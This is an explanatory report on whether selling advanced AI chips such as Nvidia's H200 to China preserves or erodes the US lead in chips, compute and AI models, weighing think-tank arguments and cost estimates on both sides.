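# Does Selling Advanced AI Chips to Rivals Preserve or Erode a Lead That Matters for Safety?

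## The chips, the export rules and three kinds of lead

AI chips are the processors on which companies train and run large AI models. A country that sells its best chips to a rival earns money it can spend on developing better ones, but the rival gains computing power it can use to build better models. Since 2022, governments, companies and researchers have argued, mostly over American sales to China, about whether this trade increases or reduces the seller's lead. The answer matters for AI safety because many plans for developing AI carefully depend on someone careful being ahead. A developer or country can stop to test a model, or hold one back, only if it has time to do so before a rival overtakes it.

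### What an AI chip does

Training and running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the results. A graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for video games, suits this work far better than an ordinary processor because it applies one instruction to many numbers at once. In 2017 Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, added circuits to its GPUs that each multiply two four-by-four grids in one tick of the chip's clock, which takes 64 multiplications (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). Later versions handle bigger grids and shorter numbers. A 16-bit number takes half the memory of a 32-bit one, and AI models tolerate the rounding.

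Compute is processing power, counted in operations per second. To add up chips of different makes, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip from 2022. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, with Nvidia supplying over 60% of it.

Training a leading model takes thousands of chips working at once. An H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations a second. The largest training runs had passed 10^26 operations by 2025, which would take one chip at full speed about 3,000 years and 100,000 chips about twelve days. Real runs take longer, partly because the model does not fit in one chip's memory. Developers split it across many chips, which must exchange results at every step before any can continue. Training time therefore depends on the speed of the links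 between chips as well as the speed of the chips, and American officials included both speeds in their first export rule.

### What limits production

The logic die is the silicon that does the arithmetic. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all leading logic dies. A die cannot be larger than the area a lithography machine, which prints the circuits, can expose in one shot. Nvidia's dies had grown close to that limit, and with its 2024 generation the company began joining two dies into one chip.

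High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory dies that sit beside the logic die and feed it data. Only three companies make it in quantity: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Demand keeps rising because computing power has grown faster than memory, and a chip whose memory is too slow spends much of its time waiting for data. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit computing power of Nvidia's top data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and speed of their memory took 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. Over a decade, those rates compound to roughly 130-fold growth in computing power and eightfold growth in memory.

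Advanced packaging then mounts the logic dies and memory stacks on a shared base with fine wiring, and TSMC does most of this too. The scarcest of these parts limits the number of finished chips, so extra logic dies cannot make up for a shortage of memory.

Chinese manufacturers work under tighter limits. The Dutch government does not let ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, sell these machines to China, so Chinese factories print their most advanced circuits with an older method that is slower and produces more defective chips. Since December 2024, US rules have also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China.

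### The order of the chips

Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips arrived in 2022, followed by Blackwell in 2024 and Rubin in 2026. The first Rubin systems had shipped by November, according to Nvidia's results for the quarter. The H100 and H200 are both Hopper chips with the same processing power, but the H200 has more and faster memory. The H20 is a Hopper chip that Nvidia scaled down to meet American limits on sales to China. It lost most of its processing power but kept most of its memory speed, so it is poor for training models but decent for running them.

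Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, makes the Ascend series. Its 910C of 2025 falls somewhat short of an H100. The 950 series followed in 2026. Huawei plans to release the 960, the first Ascend chip that should come close to an H200, at the end of 2027.

The table ranks the main chips by the measure that US export rules use, operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The figures come from the makers' specifications and don't account for memory or software, where Nvidia's advantage is often larger.

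| Chip | Maker and generation | Arrived | Processing power (H200 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia, Hopper, cut down for China | 2024 | 0.15 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 2025 | about 0.75 |
| H200 | Nvidia, Hopper | 2024 | 1 |
| B300 | Nvidia, Blackwell | 2025 | about 3.5 |
| Rubin | Nvidia, Rubin | 2026 | higher than Blackwell |

### The American rules since 2022

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. On that reasoning, the Commerce Department on 7 October restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of links between chips, along with the equipment for making such chips. Nvidia slowed the links on its best chips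 and kept selling them to China. A year later the department dropped the link test and tightened the limits on processing power, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the new limits.

**The H20 dispute, 2025.** In April the Trump administration stopped H20 sales by requiring a licence for them. By August it had agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. In November, on NVIDIA's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), finance chief Colette Kress said that large orders from China had never materialised. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) noted that Blackwell chips stayed off the Chinese market throughout.

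In December 2025, President Trump announced he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. This partly restored the older policy that Sullivan had rejected, since the H200 was already a generation behind Nvidia's best chip.

In January 2026, the Commerce Department put the decision into a rule. Officials would review each application separately, subject to security conditions and a cap on volume. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects its share as an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chips first enter the United States, where the importer pays a 25% tariff, before going on to China.

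Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the change cut the performance gap between the chips the rules control and those they let through from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The gap narrowed because the H200 replaced the H20 as the best chip that a Chinese company could legally buy. As the table shows, a B300 has about 23.6 times the processing power of an H20 and about 3.5 times that of an H200. The smaller figure was out of date by the autumn, when Rubin systems shipped and widened the gap again without any change in the rules.

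### What Nvidia sold, and the halt

There was little trade in the first months. Officials granted H200 licences in May, but Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that, by Nvidia's account, the licences had attracted little interest, and that H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of the company's data-centre revenue in the second quarter. In August, Nvidia's outlook for the following quarter assumed no revenue from data-centre compute in China.

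Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. That was about 2.2% of its $107.6 billion data-centre revenue for the quarter. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing was holding back large-scale imports.

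When she announced these figures on 17 November, Kress also said that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The forecast alone is weak evidence of a halt, because the August forecast had also included no such sales and $2.4 billion followed. Her statement about shipments is firmer evidence, but it covers only that moment, and the trade had already stopped and restarted more than once.

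Kress spoke as interim chief executive because Jensen Huang, Nvidia's longtime head, had resigned on 12 November amid reports of extramarital affairs, one of them with a woman suspected of working for Chinese intelligence (Orton, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, 2026). The board reinstated Huang as president and chief executive on 23 November (Xinhua, *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director*, 2026).

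### The bills in Congress

Since April 2025, export policy has rested on decisions by the administration, which it can reverse as quickly as it made them. Congress is now close to writing part of the policy into law. On 9 December 2026, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version of the annual defence bill included three export-control bills and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. The House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. None of the three bills was law as of 9 December.

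The AI Overwatch Act, led by the Republican senator Jim Banks, would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. As described, the ban would not cover the less powerful H200, so the act would turn an existing prohibition into law and leave sales of older chips to the licensing rule.

The Chip Security Act, introduced by Republican senator Tom Cotton, targets smuggling. It would require advanced chips to carry a mechanism that reports their location, and exporters to notify the government if a chip was diverted or tampered with. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar version 42 to 0 in March.

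According to Roll Call, the MATCH Act would direct the Commerce and State departments to work with allied countries to keep chipmaking equipment from manufacturers in adversary nations. If an ally did not adopt such controls, the United States would apply its own to that ally's companies. The Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML, whose older lithography machines print circuits for AI chips.

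*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July on the move to put the bills into the defence bill, which then stalled until after the November elections. Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, and Banks said afterwards that the hearing had "made the case" for passing the controls at once (*Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, IANS, 2026). The industry has lobbied hard against the controls. In September a trade association whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google told congressional leaders that the tracking bill would feed the perception that American products cannot be trusted. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, taken out of that year's defence bill.

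### Three kinds of lead

People on both sides of the argument say they want to protect America's lead in AI, but they often mean different things by "lead".

A *chip lead* is how far one country's best AI chips are ahead of another's in performance and volume. The United States leads China through the companies that design the chips. Taiwan leads nearly every country in making them, which shows that a chip lead doesn't guarantee a lead in data centres or AI models. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, but most of them leave Taiwan. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, by Stanford HAI's count. No Taiwanese developer has a model that competes with the leading American or Chinese ones.

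A *compute advantage* is the ratio of one country's AI compute to another's. A country can gain one by buying chips. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates design no leading AI chips, but they can buy enough American ones to have more compute than countries with much stronger chip industries. The United States has a large advantage over China, though its size depends on what is counted. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's installed AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. Other countries own part of the remaining 95%, so on this estimate the American advantage is less than nineteen to one. The Chinese figure covers export-compliant Nvidia and AMD chips and Huawei's Ascends, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains, but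 leaves out smuggled chips.

It also matters whether the ratio covers all installed chips or only one year's new ones. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so about two thirds of the compute installed at the end of that year was less than a year old. If the stock tripled again and Chinese companies, starting from 5% of it, obtained 20% of the new chips, their share of the total would reach 15% within twelve months. At that growth rate, a lead in installed chips shrinks quickly once the lead in new chips does.

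A *model lead* is the number of months that pass before a rival's best AI model matches the leader's. It does not always match the other two kinds of lead. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, then the strongest reasoning model that anyone could download, and American developers took months to publish an open model as good. China led in that one category with worse chips and far less compute. A country can also have far more compute but only a small lead in models. *US vs China*, an anonymous dashboard that draws on Stanford's index, puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percentage points in early 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. Test scores don't measure a lead in months, and a few points near the top of a scale can take a long time to close, but the gap narrowed while American companies owned most of the world's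 AI compute.

A chip sale affects these leads at different speeds. The seller's compute lead shrinks as soon as the buyer has the chips running. The seller's chip lead doesn't change at first, but it may grow some years later if the revenue pays for better designs. The model lead, which could allow time for safety work, changes only to the extent that chips and compute produce better models.

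## The case that chip sales keep the seller ahead

People who defend chip sales to China rarely want to sell everything. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the United States should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. John Villasenor proposed a similar ceiling in August 2025 in Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025), a commentary for the Washington think tank. He wanted American companies to sell China "highly capable (though not the most capable)" chips. Both men think that selling good chips leaves the United States further ahead than selling none. The argument has five premises:

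1. Designing a chip costs a great deal before the first sale, so a company with a larger market can pay for more research.
2. When the US government refuses a sale, the rival's own chipmakers get the money.
3. Developers who build on Nvidia's software find it costly to leave.
4. A country that depends on American chips is open to American pressure.
5. Chips one generation old don't bring the buyer level with the seller.

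Nvidia stands to profit if governments accept this, but think tanks and academics with no chips to sell make the same argument.

### A larger market pays for more research

The economic argument comes from *Export Controls Shrink the Global Markets U.S. Semiconductors Need to Survive*, which the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, published in July 2023. A chip company pays most of its costs before it sells anything. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that designing a chip for the 5-nanometre manufacturing process costs about $540 million, compared with $175 million for the older 10-nanometre process. Each chip after the first costs comparatively little to make, so profit per chip rises with volume, and the company can put some of that profit into its next design.

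ITIF illustrates this with an invented firm that has fixed costs of $400,000, spends another $10,000 to make each unit, and sells each for $14,500. (ITIF prints $14,450, but its results follow only from the higher price.) Each sale contributes $4,500 towards the fixed costs, so the firm breaks even at the 89th. If export controls limit its market to 75 units, it loses $62,500. If it can sell another 25 abroad, it makes a $50,000 profit. If it must also spend 20% of its revenue on research to stay competitive, it has to sell 250 units to break even.

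Nvidia passed its break-even point long ago. Its $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue in one quarter was about 200 times McKinsey's estimate of the cost of designing a 5-nanometre chip. Nvidia's survival is not in question, so the premise depends on whether extra revenue leads to extra research. ITIF and Boston Consulting Group have each built models to estimate the size of this effect.

The 25% charge on H200 sales weakens the mechanism. ITIF welcomed the sales but opposed the charge in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (18 December 2025). If the invented firm had to absorb a 25% charge on its 25 exports, it would earn $875 on each instead of $4,500 and would still lose money overall. Nvidia's margins are much wider, so the charge would take a smaller share of its profit.

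The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, made a broader version of this argument in July 2023, as the Biden administration prepared to tighten its export rules. It warned that repeated broad restrictions would weaken the industry that Congress had voted to subsidise a year earlier.

Money for research protects the lead in chips. It helps the lead in AI models only later, when American AI developers buy the better chips, and only if they get them earlier or in larger numbers than Chinese developers do.

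### Refused sales go to Huawei

A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia still needs chips. On an earnings call on 28 May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion and complained that it was closed to American companies. Shielding Chinese chipmakers from that competition "only strengthens them abroad", he said, according to AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). On 1 December 2026, he told two House committees that restrictions could leave Huawei with a protected home market in which to expand its scale, technologies and standards, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he said. Huawei became the world's largest supplier of mobile network equipment while the United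 States had no large maker of its own.

If Huawei instead makes the 25 extra sales in ITIF's example, its cost per chip falls and it can fund the next Ascend. Its customers also find faults in its chips and write software for them. ITIF argued in December 2025 that Huawei can take this business without matching Nvidia chip for chip, because it wires large numbers of weaker chips into what it calls supernodes. ITIF credits the Atlas 950 supernode, which uses 8,192 chips, with 6.7 times the processing power of an Nvidia NVL144 system, which has 144 dies.

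Villasenor extends the argument beyond China. Huawei sells phones and other devices across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, and he expects future AI services to split their computing between such devices and data centres. If Huawei's chips nearly match the best American chips, buyers who already own its devices have a reason to choose its data-centre equipment too. On this view, a ban on selling chips to China also reduces American companies' sales in countries where they are free to sell.

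In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, Mueller argues that export controls push Chinese firms towards local suppliers, strengthening the rival Washington fears. He also notes that Beijing set up a $47 billion chip fund in May 2024 and discourages its companies from buying Nvidia's products. This weakens his case somewhat, because if Beijing would spend the money whatever Washington did, American sales can do little to slow Huawei.

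Nvidia can take a sale from Huawei only if Huawei has a chip to sell. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, H200 imports add to China's supply without reducing Huawei's sales that year, though they could still discourage investment in new factories. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Albergotti (2025), in *The biggest fear in the AI race*, that Nvidia would sell a lot in China because Huawei's chips are "lousy". He attributes their poor quality to export controls, since the first Trump administration stopped TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei.

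Allen's point is about the ability to make chips, and Huang's is about the sale of finished ones. A government can allow H200 sales to reduce demand for Ascends while denying Huawei the factories and equipment to make better chips. Sales are most likely to keep the seller ahead under this combination, because Huawei would face both competition at home and a limit on how fast it could improve.

### Software that ties developers to Nvidia

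Nvidia's chips run on CUDA, a set of programming tools and code libraries that Nvidia built for its own hardware. AI developers usually write their models in a framework such as PyTorch, which turns their instructions into calls to CUDA's libraries. Nvidia has spent almost two decades tuning those libraries. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, works most directly with Huawei's own framework, MindSpore. A team that moves from CUDA to CANN has to rewrite and retest parts of its code, and may find that a routine it relied on runs slowly or doesn't exist.

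Developers stay on a software platform because switching takes effort. They also make it more attractive to others by publishing tools for it and training colleagues on it. ITIF warned in December 2025 that the difficulty of switching would also help Huawei, since developers who had moved to its CANN platform might not want to come back. It saw strong Chinese demand for Nvidia's H200s as a chance to keep developers on CUDA.

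Some opponents of the controls don't expect this to work. Kumar (2025), an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, called for the United States to abandon them in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*, published on 3 December 2025. He blamed the controls for losing the United States a market and for turning chips into a matter of Chinese national pride. He doubted that American companies would ever win back their share, even if Washington lifted the controls. Albergotti, whose report explains the White House's hopes for CUDA, wrote that few people believe American technology will become the standard in China.

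Lock-in protects Nvidia's market share, and through it the chip lead, but not the model lead. A Chinese developer with Nvidia chips and years of CUDA experience will probably train a better model than it would on Ascends. The first of three principles Huang gave the Senate was that the United States does best when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". By that standard, a strong Chinese model trained on H200s is a success for the United States, though not for someone trying to preserve a model lead.

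### Dependence as leverage

The fourth premise is that a customer's dependence gives the seller power. On a podcast released on 30 November 2026, Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial services company Gavekal, compared the approach to a drug dealer's. Nvidia wants to "hook" China, he said, "and then once they're hooked up, we have power over them".

A threat to stop selling works if the buyer would lose more than the seller and would need a long time to find a replacement. AI chips meet the first condition only in part. A country that loses its oil supply runs short within months, but chips already in a data centre keep working, so a country that loses its chip supply loses growth in computing power. If its stock of AI compute would otherwise have tripled in a year, as the world's did in 2025, losing all new supply would leave it with a third of what it expected by the end of that year.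 In practice the loss would be smaller, because Huawei would fill part of the gap.

Threatening to cut off chip sales also gives the buyer a reason to reduce its dependence on them. In September 2025, a month after Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume, the Chinese government banned its companies from buying Nvidia's products, according to ITIF. ITIF took this as proof that the American ban had been giving Beijing what it wanted. But Beijing may also have been reacting to how easily Washington could cut off its supply.

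In 2026, Chinese restrictions kept Nvidia from selling all the H200s that its American licences covered. Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge on the chips in the first half of its financial year, according to EconoTimes, which cites the company's filing. The leverage that the United States gains from selling chips to China depends on how many of them Chinese companies use, and Beijing can limit that number.

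A seller that uses chip sales for leverage gives up some of its compute advantage now and hopes to win it back by stopping sales when the advantage matters more. This works only if the government is willing to cut off a trade that has become valuable to its own companies. Nvidia would by then have large sales to China, and so a strong reason to lobby against a cutoff.

### One generation behind

ITIF and Villasenor both respond to the fear that chip sales would arm a rival by pointing to limits on the quality of the chips sold. ITIF argued in December 2025 that selling the H200 would give China good American chips but not the best ones.

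Selling only older chips keeps the buyer behind in chip quality by definition. The lead in total computing power also depends on how many chips each side has. A Chinese company can match one B300 with about three and a half H200s, though it then needs more electricity and has to link more chips together, which wastes some of their computing power. These drawbacks slow a buyer down, but a rich one can pay for the extra chips and electricity. Older chips keep the buyer behind in total computing power only if the seller also limits how many it ships, or if the buyer can't afford to make up the difference.

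ITIF also argues that China doesn't need H200s to compete, because by its figures China has about a quarter of the world's data-centre capacity, compared with 44% for the United States, and more than it can use. Epoch AI, however, estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute. Its count of AI chips by owner is a better measure of what Chinese developers can train on than data-centre capacity. ITIF also reports strong Chinese demand for H200s, which suggests that the spare capacity consists of poorer chips, or of data centres in the wrong places.

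### The White House view of December 2025

President Trump's decision to allow H200 sales put much of this argument into policy. Two days later, on 10 December 2025, Albergotti reported the reasoning of administration officials, citing people familiar with their thinking. The officials expected H200 sales to slow Huawei, because Chinese companies with good Nvidia chips would develop their technology on CUDA and put less effort into a replacement. They also thought the number of chips would be too small for Chinese cloud companies to threaten American ones abroad. They had announced no limit, but they could control the total because every sale needed a licence.

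These two expectations could both be partly right, although a volume too small to help Chinese AI companies would seem too small to hurt Huawei. Suppose Nvidia sold China 200,000 H200s. That would add little more than 1% to the world's AI compute, which Stanford HAI puts at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. It would also equal the processing power of about 270,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, a large order for one company to lose. But if China has 5% of the world's compute, as Epoch AI estimates, the same shipment would increase its stock by more than a fifth.

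Four months earlier, Villasenor had called it "naive and short-sighted" to keep chip sales very low, arguing that scarcity drives Chinese investment. If he is right, the officials' low volumes would have left Huawei's incentives largely unchanged.

The plan would also license approved buyers to buy chips about 18 months behind the best American ones, close enough to keep the buyers "hooked". Because the lag is fixed, the permitted chips would keep improving. The B300 arrived in 2025, so a strict 18-month lag would make it available to China by mid-2027 at the latest. The AI Overwatch Act's ban on Blackwell-class chips would prevent that.

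Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, defended the decision as a return to the "sliding scale", under which the United States for decades allowed more advanced exports as its own technology improved. Jake Sullivan rejected that policy in 2022. In Thompson's view, the controls had taken revenue from a leading American company without stopping Huawei from building systems that could train large models.

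Officials took the Chinese Communist Party's signals that it might limit H200 purchases as support for their view, inferring that the Party too expected imports to weaken the incentive to build Chinese chips. The signals are reasonable evidence of what Beijing believes, but they also mean that the policy works only as far as Beijing allows the purchases.

### The satellite precedent

Critics of export controls often point to the American satellite industry. In 1998 Congress reacted to allegations that two American satellite makers had helped Chinese engineers improve their rockets while investigating failed launches. It moved commercial satellites onto the list of military goods that the State Department controls under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Once the change took effect in March 1999, selling a television satellite to a European operator required much the same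 approval as selling a weapon.

*Rethinking Export Controls* (2020), by the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, puts the American share of the world satellite market at about 75% before the new export rules and less than half by 2012. European companies advertised "ITAR-free" satellites with no American parts. In a Commerce Department survey of nearly 1,000 respondents, 35% said they had lost sales of space products and services between 2009 and 2012 because of export controls.

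People disagree about how much of the decline the rules caused. CNAS says only that they "likely impaired" the industry. Demand for satellites fell sharply after the telecoms boom ended in 2000, and European makers merged into larger groups with government support. Operators order only a few dozen large satellites a year, so market shares swing widely. The companies in the survey also had an interest in looser rules, and a count of those that lost sales doesn't show how much they lost. The best evidence against the rules is that ITAR-free satellites often sold for more than American equivalents, according to CNAS. Customers were apparently paying extra to avoid the American licensing system, which neither weak demand nor European subsidies would explain.

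Even if the rules caused most of the decline, the comparison with AI chips is loose. American satellite makers lost business from allied countries, where European companies already offered good alternatives. The AI chip rules mainly restrict sales to China, and no European or Japanese company offers a substitute for Nvidia. In a law passed at the end of 2012, Congress eased the satellite rules to allow freer sales to friendly countries but kept the ban on exports to China.

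CNAS cites a closer parallel from the chip industry. Congress's auditors found in 2002 that American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China had little effect, because European and Japanese companies kept selling machines less than two generations behind the best. Huawei is the only substantial competitor in AI chips, so the premise that refused sales go to competitors depends on how many good chips Huawei can make.

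### What has to be true

Exports add to the rival's compute (the supply effect). Sales keep the seller ahead only if two gains together outweigh this. The first is the revenue effect, in which export sales pay for research that improves the seller's lead. The second is a delay in domestic substitution, the rival's replacement of imported chips with its own.

Revenue from chip sales helps the seller stay ahead only if Nvidia uses it for research it would otherwise have skipped, and American AI developers benefit from the results well before Chinese ones do. Sales delay China's switch to domestic chips only if the quality of Huawei's chips falls within a fairly narrow range, good enough to win the customers Nvidia has to turn away but poor enough that those customers would choose an H200. Beijing must also let them choose, which it mostly did not do in 2026.

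Volume is harder to get right, because Nvidia's revenue, Chinese developers' attachment to CUDA and Huawei's lost sales all increase with the number of chips that Nvidia sells to China, but so does Chinese compute. The case therefore works only if sales are high enough to change what Huawei and Chinese developers do, but low enough to leave the American compute advantage largely intact.

The argument is also stronger if the competition in AI lasts a decade than if it is decided in the next two or three years, because the rival gains compute years before the seller can turn the revenue into a better chip.

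## The case that chip sales help the rival catch up, and the case for capped sales

Defenders and opponents of chip sales both judge the sales by their effect on the American compute advantage. Defenders think the United States can sell good chips and still keep a large advantage, while opponents think even modest sales shrink it quickly.

Part of their reason is that a small sale can halve the seller's advantage when the buyer starts with very little compute. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 5, a ratio of 20 to 1. If American companies send 5 of their units to China, the United States loses a twentieth of its compute, but China's doubles, and the ratio falls to 9.5 to 1. If the 5 units are instead extra chips that Nvidia makes for export, the United States loses no compute, but the ratio still falls to 10 to 1.

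### Imports add to what China can make

This argument depends on China being short of chips, since otherwise an imported H200 would just replace an Ascend. Chris McGuire estimated the shortage in detail in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published in December 2025 by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. He combined Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans for new chips with estimates of how many each company could make.

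McGuire deliberately used generous estimates of Huawei's output. He assumed it would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025 (twice the highest estimate of completed chips he found), 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. On those figures, Huawei would produce only about 5% as much compute as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Its share falls because Nvidia's chips improve faster. By the measure used in export rules, Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and McGuire expected it to be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. On paper, Huawei's 2026 Ascend 950 chips are weaker than their predecessor, the 910C. He attributes this to limits on chipmaking equipment, which keep SMIC, China's leading manufacturer, on an older process.

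His comparison covers only two companies, but adding others would favour the United States. By his figures, the Chinese designer Cambricon would add about 12% to Huawei's total for 2025, while Google's own AI chips would add 34% to Nvidia's.

*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, estimates China's AI chip output in 2026 at 1–2% of American production. It concludes that Huawei would sell everything it made whether or not Nvidia was in the market, so H200s would add to Chinese compute and replace very little of it. Beijing could also guarantee Huawei's sales by telling state bodies and operators of critical infrastructure to buy Chinese chips.

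### Many older chips can match fewer new ones

Khan and colleagues also tested the claim that H200s are safe to sell because they are a generation old. They compared the cost of two training clusters of equal power, one of H200s and the other of B300s.

Under the measure in the export rules, one B300 equals about 3.5 H200s. That measure fully counts the B300's fast arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, which the H200 can't do. When Khan and colleagues wrote, developers were not yet using this feature at scale for training. With 8-bit numbers, an eight-chip B300 server has 2.25 times the processing power of an eight-chip H200 server.

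The researchers took cloud rental prices, $41.24 an hour for a B300 server and $22.58 for an H200 server, as a guide to purchase prices. They took the split between servers, networking and energy from Epoch AI's data on 41 clusters that had trained leading models. Their figures give roughly these costs:

| Part of the cost | B300 cluster | H200 cluster of equal power |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 71 | 87 |
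| Links between servers | 19 | 43 |
| Energy | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 145 |

Khan and colleagues put the extra cost at around 50%. Most of it comes from linking more than twice as many servers, and very large clusters also need more layers of network switches. They expected the Chinese government to pay at least part of the difference. But if developers learned to train with 4-bit numbers, H200s would deliver only about a fifth as much compute per dollar as B300s.

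Running a finished model, or inference, depends more on memory speed, where the H200 is stronger. Nvidia advertised Blackwell systems as 30 times faster than the H200 at inference. Khan and colleagues divided that figure by 2 for 4-bit arithmetic that developers weren't yet using at scale, by 3.5 for fast links that most workloads don't need, and by 2.5 for Blackwell's higher price, which left an advantage of about 1.7 times per dollar. But industry experts told them that H200s would be 2.5 to 5 times worse value for large models answering users at normal commercial speeds, which is much of what leading AI companies sell. The H200 is therefore a better substitute for Blackwell in training than in commercial inference.

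A chip's usefulness also depends on its age. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters relied mainly on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. Developers had typically trained leading models on each generation for about four years, so Khan and colleagues expected Hoppers to remain relevant throughout 2026. With Rubin systems now shipping, an H200 sold today is less useful for matching the leading American developers than one sold a year ago, but it is still better than any chip Huawei sells.

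### What the extra compute would buy

Opponents expect the rival to use the compute to build better models. A developer with more chips can train larger models and run more experiments while developing them. It can also let a model work longer on each question, or run many copies of a model as agents. Khan and colleagues add that AI systems increasingly help with AI research, so compute for running models may speed up the development of new ones.

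With more chips, Chinese cloud companies could also sell services abroad and spend the proceeds on model research. McGuire found no sign that any Chinese company had built a large AI data centre outside China, and American cloud companies were investing about seven times as much in data centres as Chinese ones. He blamed the shortage of chips for the difference. This turns the revenue argument for exports into an argument against them, because a buyer can earn money for years from a chip that Nvidia is paid for once.

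David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, expects compute to be the deciding factor because China is strong in other areas, such as engineering talent and energy. McGuire says China matches or surpasses the United States in everything except AI hardware. This is hard to reconcile with the American lead in models unless compute explains nearly all of that lead. Estimating how many months of lead a given compute ratio provides is a separate, harder problem.

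### How far sales could cut the advantage

Khan and colleagues estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would obtain 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China would. The lower figure compares chips by their 8-bit arithmetic. For the higher figure, they assumed that about 70% of American compute could use 4-bit arithmetic, at three times the speed. That multiplies the American total by 2.4 and leaves China's unchanged, since Huawei's chips can't do 4-bit arithmetic.

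They then modelled unrestricted H200 sales. They assumed that Chinese buyers would spend as much as they would have spent on a China-specific Blackwell chip, that this would buy 70% as much compute, and that the Chinese government would add up to $15 billion in subsidies. The American advantage in new compute fell to between 4.0:1 and 1.3:1 if developers kept to 8-bit arithmetic, and to between 6.7:1 and 2.1:1 if American companies used 4-bit arithmetic at scale. (One sentence in the study assigns the first range to heavy 4-bit use, but it appears to be missing a "not".) Within each range, the result depends mainly on how much China buys. The study's summary gives the lowest ratio as 1.2:1 rather than 1.3:1.

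The comparison with 21 to 49 overstates the effect of exports because smuggling causes part of the fall. The scenarios with H200 sales include some smuggled Blackwells, while the starting figure includes none. Those scenarios also put no limit on sales, but Washington imposed one five weeks later.

McGuire considered sales of 3 million H200s to China in 2026, a volume he thought consistent with the share of revenue Nvidia used to earn there. That would be about 9% of the compute Nvidia made that year. In Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, he said it would at least triple the compute China could add in 2026. China could not otherwise make that much in a year until 2028 or 2029. By his figures, if Huawei makes 4% as much compute as Nvidia, Nvidia's output is 25 times Huawei's. If 9% of Nvidia's output went to China, the rest of the world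 would get only about seven times as much compute as China would get from Nvidia and Huawei combined.

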